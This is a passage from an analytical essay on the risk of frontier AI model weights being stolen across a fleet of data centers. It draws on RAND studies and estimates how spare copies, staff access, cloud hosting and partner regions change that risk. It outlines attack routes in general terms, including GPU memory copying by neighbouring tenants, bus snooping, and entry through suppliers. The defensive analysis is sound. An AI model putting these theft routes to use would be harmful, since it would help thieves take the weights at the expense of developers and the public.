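The pure weakest-link model fits a thief who makes a single attempt, at the least secure site. The best-shot model applies only if no site holds a complete copy of the weights. Neither situation seems usual for a commercial AI model.

### Less secure copies

If the series rule is right, strong security at ten sites does not protect a weaker copy at an eleventh. RAND takes the same view in its 2024 study, which lists 38 ways to steal weights, including finding an additional copy with less protection than the main one.

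The supporting cases involve ordinary data rather than model weights. Thieves stole a laptop on which an employee of the US Department of Veterans Affairs kept records of 17.5 million people. Attackers got Uber's user data from backups outside its main systems. In 2017 a Heathrow Airport employee dropped an unencrypted USB stick in the street, with confidential security plans on it. Better protection for the main copy would not have helped in any of these cases, but they don't show how often spare copies defeat good security.

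An operator may not know about every copy of its weights. RAND mentions backups, researchers' working copies and files left over from training. In her May 2025 talk, Thiergart said that researchers at AI companies sometimes still kept weights on their own hardware and laptops, though she expected this to become rarer. A usable copy on a laptop belongs in the same calculation as the copies held at sites.

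The nested fleet from the discussion of shared faults has two sites in each of five regions and a yearly theft risk of 8.2%. If ten laptops also held the weights, each with a 1% yearly chance of having them stolen, the fleet's risk would rise to 17.0%, so the laptops would add more risk than all ten data centers.

RAND recommends centralising copies of the weights. From level 2 of its five security levels, a developer keeps weights only on servers and either prevents stray copies or regularly searches for them. At level 3, the developer stores them in a small number of centrally managed places, where researchers can't simply make another copy. Copying the weights to a new data center then requires several people, including a senior executive, to approve a fixed number of copies.

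A central system that controls every copy can introduce a fleet-wide fault. In this example, though, removing the ten laptops would lower the fleet's risk even if the new central system raised the chance of such a fault from 1% to 10%.

### People who can reach the weights

The series rule also applies to people, because each person who can copy the weights is another way to lose them. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless developers aggressively cut the number of people with access, for example to the low tens. Others doubted that such a cut was necessary, feasible or justified.

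The study's level 3 allows at most 20 people to make copies of the weights, 50 to work directly with them on an isolated network, and 100 to run their own code on them through a connection that restricts output.

Suppose each person with full access has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of taking a bribe, giving in to a threat or having their credentials stolen. The yearly risk that this happens to at least one of them is 0.2% with twenty people, 1.0% with a hundred and 9.5% with a thousand. If each person's chance were one in a million, the risk with a thousand people would be only 0.1%, and it would be hard to justify disrupting their work. The experts may therefore disagree partly because nobody has measured each person's chance.

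More restrictive software could ease the trade-off, as RAND suggests. If it made each person ten times less likely to lose the weights, a thousand people could use it at the same risk as a hundred without it. Requiring two people to approve each copy could help even more. If people give in independently, the chance that at least two out of twenty do so in the same year is about 1 in 500,000. But a foreign government that can recruit one of them may well be able to recruit a second, so the real chance is probably higher.

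Limits on each person's output have the same weakness as limits on each site's. RAND gives the example of a 1-gigabyte monthly allowance for each researcher, with at most 50 accounts. One researcher would need 83 years to take a 1-terabyte model. A thief who controlled all 50 accounts would need 20 months, or five months if the weights were compressed from 16 bits each to 4. RAND advises developers to treat the weights as at least ten times smaller than they are, which would cut the 20 months to two at most.

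The experts also disagreed about whether output limits are worthwhile. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they would be ineffective and seriously harm legitimate use.

### Knowledge that developers can't lock up

Weights are easier to centralise than the knowledge behind them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report, extends the earlier framework to the techniques and know-how that make models better. These exist in code, documents, conversations and researchers' memories. A thief who takes the weights may also learn some of the techniques, but a leaked technique can spread without them.

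They mainly recommend compartmentalisation, which means dividing the insights into groups and giving each person access to as few as possible. At the fourth of their five levels, technical barriers should confine even a planted employee to a single group. At the fifth, nobody with access to one of the most sensitive groups may work in another.

This resembles the building plan split between ten places. It also changes the argument about using different suppliers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend separate supply chains for different compartments at the highest level, in case a government has compromised some suppliers but not others. That makes sense when each compartment holds a different secret, but a fleet's sites all hold the same one.

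The report draws on a workshop with 20 participants and interviews with eight experts. They largely agreed about basic security, but measures that would slow research were highly controversial. Much as in the 2024 argument over access, the dispute was mostly about whether a particular organisation would gain enough from strict measures, not whether the measures were necessary or expensive.

### How developers serve models in 2026

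According to *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026), developers train models in a few tightly managed clusters. To serve customers, they copy the finished model to rented machines in many places, where it stays in GPU memory for long periods. The paper names OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral among the companies that give up physical control of the hardware in this way.

A cloud company such as AWS, Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud then owns the servers and the network, while the developer controls the software that runs the model. Other customers may use the same network or racks, and sometimes the same physical servers. RAND also considers an arrangement in which a separate organisation runs the model on its own premises.

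Jain and colleagues describe three positions from which a thief could reach the weights without breaking into the developer's software:

- another machine on the cloud company's network
- another customer's GPU on the same high-speed connection
- physical access to the server

The paper cites one experiment in which an observer rebuilt a neural network exactly by watching traffic between a server's main processor and its GPU. In another, a neighbouring machine copied the contents of GPU memory without interrupting the service. According to the paper, most models run without confidential computing because it slows them by about 10 to 20%, although the survey by Zhou and colleagues put the slowdown for most queries below 7%.

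The paper proposes its own defence, which creates some incentive to stress the danger. The defence is software that scrambles the arrangement of the weights in memory, making stolen fragments harder to reassemble. It barely slowed Llama and Qwen models in tests. It is meant to make theft more difficult, not impossible, and it offers no protection if a thief takes over the host's operating system. It would add one more layer of defence at each site.

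Some of these arrangements would fall short of RAND's level 3, which forbids keeping weights on machines shared with other organisations or giving any outside service access to the weights. This fits Thiergart's estimate for 2025. Developers may have tightened their arrangements since then. Anthropic, for example, has described early limits on outbound data, but outsiders seldom know how many copies a developer keeps or where.

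Renting from clouds adds a fourth level to the model of shared faults, because one company's management systems may control several regions. Suppose a single cloud company runs all five regions of the nested fleet, and the fleet-wide 1% already includes its faults. A first site with a second company then brings three new possible faults, in the company's systems, the region and the site. If each has a 0.5% chance, the site adds 1.4 percentage points to the fleet's risk, compared with 0.92 for a new region with the existing company.

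### Two leaks

The two known leaks of leading models both fit the series rule. In 2023 Meta shared its LLaMA model with outside researchers who applied for it, and about a week after the announcement somebody posted the weights online. In January 2024 a compressed version of an older Mistral model appeared online, and the company's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access.

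In both cases the leaked copy seems to have been one that the developer had given to somebody else, so perfect security on the developer's own servers would not have prevented the leak. But nobody had to break into a data center, so the leaks are weak evidence about the yearly risk at a serving site. Both companies had also chosen to share these models fairly widely, which a developer that sells access to a closed model would not do.

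No similar leak from 2025 or 2026 seems to be widely known. This is weak evidence of safety, because these two thefts became public only when somebody posted the files. A government that wanted to use stolen weights would probably keep the theft secret. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of major state operations they knew about had never become public.

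### One formula for the whole fleet

The nested model of shared faults can combine all the parts. The other rules help determine its three inputs, which are the yearly chances of a fleet-wide fault (g, 1% in the example), a regional fault (h, 0.5%) and a local fault (l, 0.5%).

A site's layers of defence determine l. Suppose a thief can reach the weights through either the network or the building. If the network has three independent layers that each fail 13.6% of the time, and the building has two that each fail 5% of the time, each route has a risk of about 0.25%, which together give the 0.5% in the example. If all ten sites made their network defences perfect but left their building defences unchanged, the fleet's risk would fall only from 8.2% to 5.8%. This arithmetic underlies RAND's warning about one-sided defences.

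Work on common software helps to determine g. With 1 − g split into its two parts, the formula for the whole fleet becomes

R = 1 − (1 − z) × (1 − f × exp(−X)) × ∏ over regions [(1 − h) × ∏ over copies in the region (1 − l)]

where f is the chance that a serious flaw appears in the shared software during the year, X is the total effort that goes into finding it first, and z is the chance of any other fleet-wide fault. With a 5% chance of a flaw, and the ten testing teams from the total-effort example, flaws account for about half of g.

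The rest could come from a stolen administrator's password, or from emergency access. RAND's interviewees pointed out that a few people in technical operations or a legal department may be able to reach all the encryption keys for emergencies or legal reasons. This access worried RAND's researchers because it bypasses many other defences and some of these people know little about computer security.

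The benefit of more testing is therefore limited. Halving g by testing alone would take 13 more teams, but three more would nearly halve it if the developer also halved the risk from passwords and emergency access.

Monitoring can lower all three numbers at once, because a thief who gets in still has to move the weights out. If alarms and output limits stopped half of all thefts after the break-in, the fleet's risk would fall from 8.2% to 4.2%. No change at a single site could reduce it that much. The experts' argument about output limits is therefore important, because these limits are one of the few measures that could cut the whole fleet's risk so much. However, network limits would not stop somebody from carrying a storage drive out of the building.

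### What each addition does

| Change to the nested fleet | Change in yearly risk | New risk |
|---|---|---|
| a similar site in an existing region | +0.46 points | 8.6% |
| a similar site in a new region | +0.92 points | 9.1% |
| a weaker partner's region, with one site | +4.5 points | 12.7% |
| a region that relays traffic but holds no weights | +0.09 points | 8.3% |
| half the chance of a fleet-wide fault | −0.46 points | 7.7% |

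The partner's region has a 2% chance of a regional fault and a 3% chance of a local one. The higher regional figure could reflect poorly vetted staff, badly separated networks or a government that can force the host to cooperate. Adding the region increases risk about as much as adding ten sites of the usual standard in existing regions. Even if the operator removed every local fault at its ten existing sites, the fleet would be slightly less safe than before the partner joined.

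About 1.8 of the 4.5 points come from the regional fault and 2.7 from the local one. A second site at the same partner would add 2.6 points, since it would share the region's fault but have its own local one. If the partner met the standard of the other regions before receiving the weights, its first site would add only 0.92 points. Raising the partner to that standard would therefore remove 3.6 points, far more than halving the chance of a fleet-wide fault would.

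The relay region holds nothing worth copying, but its equipment connects to the fleet's central systems. In the table, the region raises g from 1% to 1.1%. RAND describes attackers using such routes. Intruders reached the American retailer Target's customer data through a heating and air-conditioning supplier. Others broke into a poorly protected test server at the Sands hotel company and found a senior engineer's credentials there.

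Halving g removes half a percentage point of fleet-wide risk, which almost exactly offsets the half point of local risk that one similar site adds. It would offset only about a tenth of the risk that the partner's region adds.

If a similar site in an existing region brought its own testing team, it would add 0.36 points instead of 0.46.

### When the inputs are wrong

Nobody has measured g, h or l for a real fleet. RAND's feasibility scores, which rate each method of attack from 1 to 5 for five classes of attacker, are probably the closest thing to data. They are rough averages of expert opinion, and most of the experts commented on only a minority of the methods. They also assume a target with only basic security, so an operator can't convert them into yearly probabilities for its own sites.

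The inputs also depend on the attacker. According to RAND, eight of the 38 methods are probably out of reach for criminals and insiders but feasible for leading states. A government may also have dozens of zero-days. An attacker with fifty can defeat monitoring software and modest layers of defence that would stop an attacker with two. Flaws in common software matter more against such an attacker, so g is higher.

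The next table repeats the calculation with three other sets of inputs. In the first, every chance, including the partner's, is ten times lower. The second represents thieves who exploit careless sites, with g and h at 0.1% and l at 0.5%. The third represents a state that is good at attacking shared systems, with g at 10%, h at 1% and l at 0.5%. The relay region always raises g by a tenth of its value.

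| | All chances ten times lower | Mostly local faults | Mostly shared faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| fleet before any change | 0.85% | 5.5% | 18.6% |
| similar site, existing region | +0.05 | +0.47 | +0.41 |
| similar site, new region | +0.10 | +0.57 | +1.2 |
| weaker partner's region | +0.50 | +4.7 | +4.0 |
| relay region | +0.01 | +0.01 | +0.90 |
| half the chance of a fleet-wide fault | −0.05 | −0.05 | −4.5 |

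Making every probability ten times lower hardly changes the comparisons. The partner's region still adds about ten times as much risk as a similar site in an existing region. An operator can therefore rank these options without knowing the overall level of risk, as long as it has a fair idea of how likely the different faults are relative to each other.

The three additions that hold weights also rank in the same order in every column. A similar site adds the least risk in an existing region and more in a new one, and the weaker partner's site adds the most. The partner's site would add the most even without the series rule. If a single thief made one attempt a year at the worst site, a similar site would add no risk, but the partner's would raise the risk from 2.0% to 5.9%.

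The value of protecting central systems is much less certain. Against thieves who exploit local faults, halving g offsets only a tenth of the risk added by a similar site in an existing region. Against the state in the last column, it offsets the risk from eleven such sites, and even that from the partner's region. As a rule of thumb, halving g offsets the risk from one similar site if g is at least twice l. The effect of the relay region is just as uncertain. It is worse than another copy in an existing region if it raises g by more than about l, as it does in the last column.

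The column for local thieves is probably more reliable than the one for states, because RAND's experts agreed much more closely about what weaker attackers can do than about what the strongest can do. A fleet faces both kinds of attacker, and the risks from separate groups add up roughly as the risks from separate sites do. An operator worried mainly about criminals would start with its weakest buildings, while one worried mainly about a foreign government might start with the login system.

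### What happens if the operator refuses

All these figures compare opening a site with doing nothing, but the customers it would have served may still need capacity. If the operator turns down a well-run region, commercial pressure may later lead it to accept a worse one. The well-run region adds 0.92 points of risk and the weaker partner's adds 4.5, so refusing the well-run region increases the expected risk if there is more than about a one in five chance that the operator then accepts the weaker partner's.

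The operator could also put the extra machines into an existing site. This avoids keeping a copy of the weights in another building, but a larger site needs more staff, suppliers and deliveries. If the expansion raised that site's local risk from 0.5% to 1%, the fleet's risk would rise by 0.46 percentage points, as much as opening a similar site in the same region.

Customers could also go to another developer, which might open the same kind of site with the same host to serve them. The first developer's weights would be safer, which benefits its shareholders. But for a government worried about what thieves could do with any leading model, refusing the site may have changed only whose weights could be stolen there.
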